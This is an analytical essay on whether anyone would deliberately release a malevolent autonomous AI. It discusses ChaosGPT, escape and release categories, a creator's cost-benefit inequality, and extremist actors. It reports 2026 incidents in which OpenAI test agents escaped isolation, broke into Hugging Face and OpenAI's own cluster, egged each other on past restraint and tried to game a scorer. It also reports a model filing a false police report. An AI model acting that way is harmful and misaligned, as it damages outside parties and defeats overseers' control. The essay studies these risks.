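# Would anyone deliberately release a malevolent autonomous AI, and would the major powers prevent it?

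## What it means to release a malevolent autonomous AI

A malevolent AI is an AI system that someone has deliberately given harmful goals. Researchers have written about the possibility since at least the mid-2010s, usually as a side issue to the worry that well-meaning developers will build a harmful system by mistake. Malevolent AI became easier to picture in 2023, when programmers began to wrap language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in software that lets them pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Anyone can type a harmful goal into such a program.

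Whether anyone would deliberately release a malevolent autonomous AI that could cause a catastrophe and could not be recalled depends at least as much on people and governments as on the technology. One reassuring answer is that hardly anyone able to release such a system would want to, because it would endanger them too. On this view, the few people who wouldn't care about the danger would be unable to release one, and the major powers have every reason to keep it that way. This answer is hard to judge because writers on the subject use "rogue", "malicious", "dangerous" and "deployed" to mean several different things.

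### Malevolent or merely misaligned

In February 2016 the AI scientist Yann LeCun wrote on Facebook, partly in jest, that an AI could take over the world only if someone had specifically designed it to be malevolent and unstoppable. He thought this unlikely, and added that the remedy would be a second, narrower AI built only to destroy the first. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI. He wrote that people there and elsewhere were worried about convergent instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, that serve almost any final goal and harm people along the way.

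He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on optimisation. A system that maximises an objective depending on only k of n variables will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. In a toy example, a controller runs a factory beside a river, and output x₁ and clean water x₂ compete for the same ten units, so x₁ + x₂ = 10. If the designers tell the controller to maximise x₁, it sets x₁ = 10, which leaves x₂ = 0 and a town downstream without water. Nobody wanted this outcome, and the calculation involves no hostility to the town.

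*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents a newer version of the worry, which starts from self-preservation. An AI with a strong goal of staying in operation has reason to keep people from switching it off, and then to end its dependence on them. While it is still weaker than they are, it also has reason to hide its goals and fake agreement with its makers. In the extreme case, it removes the people who could threaten it.

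Systems of this sort are misaligned, which here means that they become harmful by mistake. Many alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems do what their makers intend) think about them more than about malevolent systems, mainly because ordinary developers in a hurry can create them. There are many more such developers than people who want a massacre.

Muehlhauser overstated the agreement, though. A few months earlier the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, had argued that intentional malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety. He pointed out that a system made dangerous on purpose is not open to the sceptics' objection that accidental dangers depend on how engineers happen to build a system and may never appear. He also argued that the deliberate case is the hardest to defend against, because a malicious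 designer can put into one system every flaw that other people produce by accident. That argument seems right, but it is only about how bad such a system would be and leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, with possible danger to societies, the species or the biosphere. The definition applies however the system came to be that way, so it covers both misaligned systems and systems built to do harm. In one of his examples, somebody asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that decimates the human population because the instructions did not make clear what counts as harm. In another, a person with the skills and means builds a rogue AI to destroy humanity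 or part of it. Bengio calls this the fastest route to a rogue AI once people know how to build one.

"Rogue" and "malevolent" overlap but don't mean the same thing. Bengio's term "rogue" depends on whether a system could do severe damage, while "malevolent" depends on what a person meant it to do. A malevolent AI can be far too weak to count as rogue, as the best-known example is.

### ChaosGPT

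An autonomous AI pursues goals over many steps without a person directing each one. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) similarly describes systems that "can pursue goals and act in the world". Bengio adds that an autonomous entity sets its own goals, but that these may be subgoals of something a human asked for. A system can therefore be autonomous while carrying out a person's request. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and a program can be autonomous and still be bad at everything it tries.

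In April 2023 an anonymous YouTube user gave Auto-GPT, an open-source program released days earlier, the goal of destroying humanity. Auto-GPT passes a goal to a language model, which breaks it into smaller tasks. The program carries out one task, sends the result back to the model with a request for the next step, and repeats the process. The user's modified version, ChaosGPT, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model through the company's official programming interface, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. It could browse the web, read and save files, exchange messages with other GPT agents and execute code.

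The user told the program to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it five goals, which someone copied into *ChaosGPT*, a post on OpenAI's user forum: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user also switched on "continuous mode", in which Auto-GPT runs until it finishes its task. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) reported that an on-screen warning discouraged using this mode because it was "potentially dangerous".

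When Vice published the fullest account of ChaosGPT, *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the program's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. It had searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found a news article on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device of 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. Later it started a second agent, also running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on deadly weapons. The second agent replied that its focus was on peace. ChaosGPT devised a plan to deceive it into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, went back to Google. The Decoder found humor in the reasoning ChaosGPT wrote for each step, which proposed to gain power by manipulating people while staying within the law.

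Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety still took the episode as a warning in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). In their view, ChaosGPT failed because it lacked the ability to form workable long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. Those were the limits of an early 2023 model. Giving it harmful goals took the user only a few lines of text.

The user may not have been serious, and the project looks like a stunt. ChaosGPT still counts as malevolent, because a person deliberately gave it harmful goals, and it was autonomous in a clumsy way. But it was never released, because the user could have stopped the program at any moment, and OpenAI could have cut off its access to the model it needed to do anything.

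### Release, escape and the creator

A release is any act that puts a system beyond its creator's power to recall it. One way is to publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A model released this way is called open-weight. Another way is to set an agent loose on the internet, running independently of its creator's computers and accounts. The second way would be much easier with a system capable of autonomous replication, meaning one that can copy itself to new computers, obtain resources and keep running without human help.

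Release is a narrower idea than deployment in the ordinary sense. A company that serves a chatbot from its own machines has deployed it but can still withdraw it, so it has not released it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines a deployment event in terms of AI technology that no group of humans could stop and that humanity could not survive. The event occurs when such technology goes into use, or when technology already in use becomes like that. The release of a malevolent AI can involve much less harm. An agent that shut down hospitals for a month would qualify if its creator had directed it to attack hospitals and could not stop it.

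A terrorist who asks a chatbot how to make a poison has misused an AI system without creating a malevolent one. The chatbot has no aim beyond answering, a person carries out every later step, and the company still controls the model. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction, treating AI help with biological weapons and the unleashing of AI agents as separate hazards within malicious use. But the same terrorist could create a malevolent autonomous AI by handing the entire project to an agent and walking away. He has also released it if he can no longer switch it off.

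With open-weight models, the developer who releases the weights may not be the creator of the malevolent AI. Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of a harmless model in good faith, and a stranger downloads them, trains the model towards harmful goals and sets it running out of reach. The laboratory's release is irrevocable, but the stranger created the malevolent AI, because the creator is whoever gives a system the goals it is released with. Yampolskiy's taxonomy covers this case. It sorts dangerous systems by cause (somebody's purpose, somebody's mistake, the environment, or the system's own self-modification) and by whether the danger arises before or after deployment. The stranger's system was made dangerous on purpose, after deployment. In 2015 Yampolskiy thought it quite likely that off-the-shelf AI software would one day work on a "just add goals" basis. He also remarked that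 reversing one sign in the function a system maximises could turn a search for cancer cures into a search for more cancer.

In 2022, researchers did something close to reversing the sign when they changed an AI system for finding non-toxic medicines so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours, Hendrycks and colleagues report, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. The system was a tool rather than an autonomous agent, but the case suggests how little work it may take to make someone else's system harmful. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) suggested in *Unethical Research* that openly published code might let people who couldn't build a malevolent system themselves convert a safe product into one. The reassuring answer therefore depends much less on the laboratory's caution than on the fears and means of outsiders, who can use everything the laboratory has made public.

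An AI system escapes when it acts outside its permitted bounds although nobody decided to release it, as several agents did in 2026 when they broke out of test environments. Critch and Krueger classify such events as involuntary deployment, along with accidental leaks, and include the case in which a running system acquires its own deployment as a goal and finds a way to achieve it. But they classify events from the standpoint of the original developers, so if a terrorist group seizes a system by force and deploys it, that is also involuntary because the developers did not consent. For the question of whether anyone would deliberately release a harmful AI, that case counts as deliberate because the group decided to deploy the system.

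Yampolskiy imagines a case that is hard to fit into the definitions. A laboratory keeps an unsafe system locked up for testing, and activists help it escape because they believe all intelligent beings should be free. If the laboratory had given the system harmful goals in order to study them, the activists have released a malevolent AI, though they neither created it nor chose its goals. They face the same danger as a creator would, so a claim that fear will deter creators must also apply to them. Otherwise, we learn too little from the claim about how likely a release is.

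### Indifference, malice and confusion

ARCHES treats deliberate release as a separate category, called voluntary deployment. It covers developers who trigger the release themselves. Critch and Krueger stress that this could happen even if most researchers knew how to align powerful systems and guard them well. They give three examples of why someone might do it.

- Indifference: people who do not care whether the human species survives deploy a powerful system in pursuit of other values, and extinction follows as a side effect.
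- Malice: a military or terrorist organisation develops the technology in the misguided hope of controlling it and threatening particular adversaries.
- Confusion: developers who would not normally threaten human welfare become convinced by morally confusing arguments, which may come from indifferent or malicious people or from an AI system.

The entry for malice is milder than its name suggests, because it describes an organisation that wants to win a conflict and wrongly expects to keep control. Nobody on the list wants humanity to end. An omnicidal actor is a person or group that wants to kill all or nearly all humans, including themselves. Bengio's genocidal human comes closer to this, although Bengio also allows for someone who targets only part of humanity and might hope to survive.

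Indifference and confusion fit the word "malevolent" less neatly than malice does. An indifferent developer may give the system a goal that sounds harmless and accept what pursuing it will do to everyone else. The sensible test is whether the creator knows that the system's goals will bring serious harm. If so, releasing it is deliberate harm, whatever else the creator hoped for. A developer who mistakenly believes the system is safe has released a misaligned system rather than a malevolent one. Confusion can fall on either side of this test, depending on whether the bad argument was about facts or ethics, and the phrase "morally confusing" suggests that Critch and Krueger meant ethics.

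### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the reassuring answer can take the form of an argument.

1. A harmful autonomous AI endangers its creator.
2. Creators who see this do not release one.
3. Those who do not mind the danger lack the means.
4. The major powers will not release one and will stop others from doing so.

Therefore deliberate release is unlikely, and design safeguards against it can wait.

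The danger in the first premise is the creator's own risk, meaning the harm that a release may bring on the creator through the system itself, punishment or retaliation. The fourth premise combines two claims, either of which could easily be true without the other. State restraint is a state's decision not to build or release a harmful autonomous AI, and state prevention is its success in stopping others from doing so. Containment, which is separate from both, means finding and shutting down a system after its release. Design safeguards are protections built into the AI system itself, as opposed to laws, policing or physical security. Their tamper resistance is how well they survive when someone who has the model's weights tries to remove them.

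This argument is a reconstruction, because no single text appears to set out all of it, and the people who supplied the parts were mostly arguing about something else. LeCun's Facebook post expresses the general attitude that a deliberately malevolent system is improbable and that defenders would cope if one appeared. Eray Özkural anticipated the third premise in *Godseed* (2014), where he called it pseudo-science to think that a runaway advance in AI could start in a garage, and held that nothing smaller than a very large nation could pay for one. He was attacking predictions of a technological "singularity", but in the same essay he tells people to worry about those who will use robots for evil deeds.

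Bengio makes observations that could support the first and fourth premises, though they support an argument for urgency as readily as one for calm. He expects that rival countries such as the United States, China and Russia would have a motive to agree on a treaty, because a rogue AI may endanger all of humanity. He compares this to the fear of nuclear war that probably brought Washington and Moscow to negotiate. He also observes that people with murderous impulses are somewhat rare and have generally lacked the means to cause a catastrophe. But he thinks a publicly available recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means, and he concludes that governments should invest massively in prevention.

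Almost nothing has been written in support of the second premise, presumably because it sounds like common sense. The closest support is the word "misguided" in Critch and Krueger's entry for malice, which implies that the organisation would reconsider if it understood what it was doing.

That entry also shows a gap in the argument. The second premise covers creators who see the danger and mind it, and the third covers those who do not mind it. Neither covers a military unit or an armed group that wants to live but wrongly believes it can control its system. Either the third premise must be extended to include overconfident creators, which makes it a much bolder claim, or the argument must rely entirely on the fourth premise to show that they would be stopped.

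The conclusion also has two parts, that a release is unlikely and that safeguards can wait. The second does not follow from the first alone, just as the low chance of a fire does not make insurance unnecessary. Whether safeguards can wait also depends on how much damage a release would do and how quickly engineers could produce them once the need was plain. And since all four premises concern what people decide to do, none of them applies to a system that becomes harmful by mistake or escapes without anyone deciding to release it.

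## The risk a creator runs by releasing one

The first two premises of the reassuring answer appeal to self-interest, holding that a harmful autonomous AI endangers whoever releases it and that people who can see the danger will hold back. This argument is stronger than it may sound, because anyone who releases an AI on the internet still lives in a world that depends on the internet and so is exposed to the harm the AI does there.

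The more damage a system can do, the more reason its creator has to fear it. A program able to shut down hospitals, banks and power stations everywhere would probably shut them down where its creator lives, and one able to kill most people would probably kill its creator too.

### How the harm comes back

Releasing a malevolent AI can harm its creator in four ways. First, the system may not distinguish friend from enemy. An agent ordered to disable banks will treat the creator's own bank like any other unless the creator writes an exception, and such exceptions are hard to word. If the system carries a list of computers it must not touch, investigators who obtain a copy can also see whose computers the creator wants to protect, which makes the creator easier to trace.

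The creator also cannot recall the system. Any mistake in its goals remains, and the system keeps running after it has done what the creator wanted, so the danger builds up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 2% chance each month of seriously harming its creator. The chance that it does so at least once in n months is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 22% after a year and 70% after five years. A creator who could switch the system off after the first month would face only a 2% chance of serious harm.

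The creator also risks punishment, since investigators may identify it through payments, rented computers, accomplices who talk, or clues in the model itself. A company or gang then faces lawsuits or prison, and a state faces sanctions or military retaliation.

Even if a creator escapes all this, the AI may destroy what they hoped to gain. An extortion gang needs victims who can still pay. A government that wants to take over a neighbour's ports and factories gains little from a system that wrecks them.

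### The choice as an inequality

A creator who weighs these dangers against the hoped-for gain will release the system only if

G > pL + qF

Here G is the expected gain, p is the chance that the system harms the creator, and L is the size of that loss. The chance that someone traces the release to the creator is q, and F is the resulting penalty, including any retaliation. G accounts for the danger of losing the prize. If the prize is worth V and the system has a chance s of delivering it intact, then G = sV. Because the creator cannot recall the system, both p and L are higher.

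The formula is crude, since it puts money, prison and death on one scale and assumes that creators decide by average outcomes. But it shows how much the two premises differ. If a harmful AI endangers its creator, the right-hand side is greater than zero. The creator will hold back only if the right-hand side is also greater than G and the creator believes that it is.

The table covers three cases. A company wants to cripple a rival, a criminal gang wants ransoms, and a state wants to disable an enemy's economy. All the figures are invented.

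| Creator | Expected gain (G) | Harm from the system (pL) | Penalty or retaliation (qF) | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $2 billion | 10% × $20 billion = $2 billion | 50% × $30 billion = $15 billion | $17 billion |
| Criminal gang | $50 million | 5% × $100 million = $5 million | 25% × $200 million = $50 million | $55 million |
| State | $100 billion | 30% × $200 billion = $60 billion | 20% × $300 billion = $60 billion | $120 billion |

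With these figures, none of the three should release an AI. The company's expected cost is more than eight times its gain, mostly because a firm with offices, staff and bank accounts is easy to find and has a lot to lose. The gang's expected cost is only slightly more than its gain. If it puts the chance of being caught at 20% rather than 25%, its expected cost drops to $45 million, which is less than it would gain.

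For a system that might kill everybody, L includes the lives of the creator and everyone the creator loves. Most people would not accept even a 1% chance of that loss for any sum of money. The second premise is therefore strongest for the releases that would be hardest to survive. It is much weaker for a system that could ruin a few thousand strangers without harming its creator.

### Would anyone be so foolish?

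In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. In the long Facebook debate that followed, LeCun wrote that engineers clever enough to build a super-intelligent machine would not be "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it bad objectives without safeguards. He compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. If the safeguards did fail, he thought people could add new terms to the machine's objective, attack it physically or use a second, defensive AI, as he had suggested in 2016.

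Russell answered with a toy problem in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch the robot off, with some small probability ε, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1, the robot's average reward is 1 − ε if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Its best policy is therefore to press the button, however small ε is, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

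Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. Russell correctly replied that this changed the problem he had set. But Zador's objection has the same form as the creator's inequality. If pressing the button carries a chance r of retaliation that stops the robot, pressing it yields only 1 − r, and the robot does better to leave the person alone whenever r is larger than ε. Retaliation deters machines as well as people if it is likely enough and they can foresee it.

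The debate was about misaligned systems, but it bears on malevolent ones because a creator's fear depends on their own estimate of the danger. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines whose values differ from ours. Russell replied that people do it all the time and cited Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which Russell took as proof that a large company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the episode was unremarkable because Facebook had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared.

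LeCun's confidence rests largely on people being able to fix a system after they notice a fault. Companies do repair products that run on their own servers this way, but his reasoning doesn't extend to a released AI, because nobody can correct the system after its release.

Bengio, who moderated the debate, suspected that the two sides disagreed partly about how much risk to accept. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio then asked how anyone could guarantee, even if engineers learn to build safe systems, that no single person would release a dangerous one out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. This was the question closest to the second premise.

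LeCun's closest answer was that societies use laws to deal with people whose aims conflict with the common good, because the threat of punishment gives those people a reason to behave. The term qF in the inequality represents this threat. He added that the same method sometimes fails with corporations and governments, which he considered a more immediate threat to humanity than AI. He also wrote that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be explicitly designed as one. That is an argument against worrying about accidents, but it gives no reason to think that nobody would design such a threat. Claiming that nobody would be foolish enough to do so is a weak reply to the possibility that someone would do it out of greed.

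### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI was running the test on several models that had fewer safeguards than its commercial products. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved.

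The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store on OpenAI's network, and then to reach the internet through it. Agents stuck on the hardest tasks began to look for answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

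Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct over six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and that 700 joined the attack. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent the following days trying to make the test's scoring program accept their cheating.

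This was an escape, not a release, and the AI was not malevolent. OpenAI had given the agents an ordinary test, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company said they had acted without malicious intent while trying to solve it. A Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack came to a similar view. The number of escapes is not evidence of how many people want to release a harmful system, but this case does show what can happen to a creator whose agents attack other people's computers.

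OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own machines, with much the same methods that they had used on an outsider's. They had already overloaded its software store and put it out of service on 4 July. From 13 July they turned to its internal network again, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A creator therefore has reason to doubt that a hostile system would leave the creator's own network alone.

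The agents also picked up goals from one another. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and stopped. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to prevent the transfer of private data. A creator who told a swarm like this to spare some targets or attack others could not rely on every agent to obey.

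OpenAI also gained nothing. The agents believed the scoring program would check whether they had found each answer by the intended method. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of hacking did not improve their scores. If a test in a well-equipped laboratory can go this wrong, a creator should put s, the chance that the system delivers the prize, well below 1.

AI from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to the Swiss news agency AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic and Meta had said so themselves. Anthropic also revealed that one of its models had sent police in Philadelphia a false report of a homicide, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The Decoder's *After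 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers, though that count includes agents that merely faked results.

### What the companies have paid

The attack disrupted OpenAI's own work at once. The company quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack and moved staff to security and alignment work. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the models it was preparing for customers. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It was cautious both because of the attack and because it was worried about the hacking abilities of Astra, its next model. A month later it delayed the launch of its newest model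 over safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

Official inquiries followed. In August a coalition of 15 American states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

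That same day Anthropic filed to sell its shares on the stock market. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned investors in the filing that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The share sale went ahead despite the inquiry, and by 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Two days later Arizona announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over what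 its attorney general called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. Reuters' *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* noted that such an investigation need not lead to charges.

As of mid-November 2026, no court or regulator appears to have fined any of these companies over the incidents. The fines California wants may also be modest. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation proven at trial. If a court found one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and arrive at far more, and an order restricting OpenAI's testing could cost much more than any fine. IBTimes UK also cautions that 80 losses of control do not mean 80 successful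 attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations.

So far, the most serious consequence for OpenAI has probably been the delay to its own research, which it imposed on itself. The 2026 incidents show what happens to a rich, visible company that admits to an accident, so they are a poor guide to what would happen to a malevolent creator. A prosecutor who could prove intent would presumably seek much more than a fine. But someone who intended the harm would have no reason to pause for several weeks of safety work, publish a report or answer letters from attorneys general.

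### Where the inequality fails

Creators act on what they believe about p, and they can be badly wrong. OpenAI knew more about its agents than almost anyone, yet Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. One of its teams had noticed an agent using the message board in late May. OpenAI also had software that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. It later calculated that the software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

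On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, another agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours.

Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* gives a reason to expect such mistakes. When the risks are very uncertain, a group of developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution. The same could happen in a weapons laboratory. In the table, the state holds back because its system has a 30% chance of damaging the state itself. If confident engineers persuade ministers that the chance is 10%, the expected harm drops from $60 billion to $20 billion and the total cost drops to $80 billion. That is less than the $100 billion gain, so the state releases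 the system even though the true danger hasn't changed.

The inequality also leaves out harm to everyone else, because L is only the creator's loss. After the July attack, the hacked company pays for the clean-up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). California argues in its complaint that governments and businesses should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. Economists call costs that fall on others externalities. Bengio sees the risks of AI as an externality for the people racing to build it, and compares them with climate change from fossil fuels and birth defects from the drug thalidomide.

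If the $20 billion in the table's first case is the total damage when a release goes wrong, and outsiders suffer nine-tenths of it, the company's own expected loss falls from $2 billion to $200 million. The company would still decide against a release, but now only because it fears being caught.

That fear depends on whether anyone can connect the attack with its source. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July. OpenAI says it made the connection through its own investigation and then notified Hugging Face, while the complaint says Hugging Face alerted OpenAI. Either way, OpenAI then publicly confirmed its role. It has been slower to disclose other incidents. Its agents entered an Australian government portal for health insurance data in June, and *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*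 (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Australian officials heard about it almost three months later. When California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it is said to have admitted to investigators.

These disclosures came from a company that had promised openness, so a creator determined to stay hidden would presumably conceal more. If the company in the table could cut its chance of being traced from 50% to 5%, its expected penalty would fall from $15 billion to $1.5 billion. With most of the damage also falling on outsiders, its total expected loss would be $1.7 billion against a gain of $2 billion, making the release profitable. A 5% chance may be too optimistic for a company, because employees talk and a deliberate attack would draw a much more determined investigation than a botched test. It seems more plausible for a state with a professional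 intelligence service, and states have already released destructive computer worms while denying responsibility.

Delay also weakens the deterrent. A release may bring its gain within days, while trials take years. The gang in the table expects a penalty equivalent to $200 million. If that penalty is five years away and the gang discounts the future by 20% a year, it is worth about $80 million to the gang today. A 25% chance of the penalty then counts as $20 million rather than $50 million, and the gang's total expected cost falls to $25 million, half of what it hopes to gain. Delay affects creators who are not criminals too, because an executive or minister who approves a dangerous project may have left office by the time the harm arrives.

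All these calculations assume a creator who wants to stay alive, free and reasonably well off. For someone who doesn't, L and F may be close to zero, so almost any gain would be enough to motivate a release. Bengio mentions a small minority of people who would welcome AI overlords, perhaps because they value intelligence over humanity, and who might give a system a strong goal of preserving itself. Such a person might want to release an AI precisely because nobody could switch it off. Omnicidal actors would even count their own deaths as part of the gain.

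## Who might release one in spite of the risk

Some people care little whether they live, and some think a release would be worth dying for. Others want to live but misjudge the danger.

Willingness to die is much more common than a wish for everyone to die. In *Agential Risks*, a survey of who might destroy the world on purpose, Torres (2016) argues that anyone trying to cause human extinction must place no value on their own survival and also want everyone else dead. Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots meet only the first condition, because they die so that their own side can survive. In the creator's inequality, a bomber's own death adds almost nothing to L, but the death of his people adds a great deal. He might therefore release an AI that would get him killed but refuse to release one that could kill everyone.

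The number of people willing to release a malevolent AI despite the risk depends on what it can do. Most of the research is about extinction, which very few people want, but an AI that wrecked one country's hospitals could appeal to terrorists with ordinary political aims. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorted dangerous people by four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction.

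### Cults that expect the end of the world

Some religious groups believe that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) calls this "cathartic utopianism". Most of these believers wait for God or some other outside force to destroy the world. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41% of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and hardly any of them are trying to hasten his return. The danger comes from the few who think they must start the destruction themselves.

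The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its leader wanted to set off an apocalyptic war and expected to emerge from it as a new Christ. The cult fails Torres's test for a group that wants extinction because it taught that its own members would be among the survivors. Heaven's Gate, an American cult, also fails the test because it did not harm anyone outside the group. In March 1997, 39 of its members killed themselves in the belief that they would board a spacecraft trailing a comet.

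Torres found no notable group that had combined the two tendencies. This is good evidence that omnicidal groups are rare, but it is less reassuring about cults in general. Aum's members didn't need to be suicidal to ignore the danger, because they thought they had supernatural protection. A creator who believes he is protected in this way will put p, the chance that the system harms him, at zero, even if engineers tell him otherwise.

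### People who want humanity to end

Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a Gaia Liberation Front manifesto that calls humankind a "virus", and a 1989 article in the *Earth First! Journal* that asked scientists to develop a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said that if pressing a button would kill him and millions of others, he would press it without hesitation. These are only statements. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which also thinks the planet would be better off without people, rejects violence.

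In September 2010, James Lee took a gun and explosives into the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and held hostages for several hours until police snipers killed him. He wanted people to stop having children, whom he described as future pollution. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone on Earth. That is a guess, and Lee's actual demand was for different television programmes, but he was plainly ready to die.

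The Chicago group RISE came closer to planning a massacre. In the 1970s it wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally minded revolutionaries, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a short version of Kallenborn and Ackerman's study. RISE needed a weapon that would spare its own members and leave the planet fit to live on, so an AI that nobody could recall would have been a poor choice. Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent letter bombs as the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial civilisation rather than the human race, and he would presumably have been reluctant to use an AI to do it.

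A few philosophers have also concluded, out of compassion, that humanity should end. Negative utilitarians believe that morality should aim to reduce suffering as far as possible. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this seems to require someone to destroy humanity painlessly, since people who don't exist can't suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. A follower would also need a weapon that was very likely to kill everyone, because an attack that left millions of injured and hungry survivors would increase suffering.

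### People who kill for its own sake

Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. They had built 99 explosive devices and planted larger propane bombs, which could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria but failed to go off. Torres writes that the two wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing four years earlier, and argues that they would have destroyed the world if they could. The evidence for this is thin, since their deeper motive seems to have been revenge on school bullies. But they clearly wanted to kill many more people than they did, and they were ready to die.

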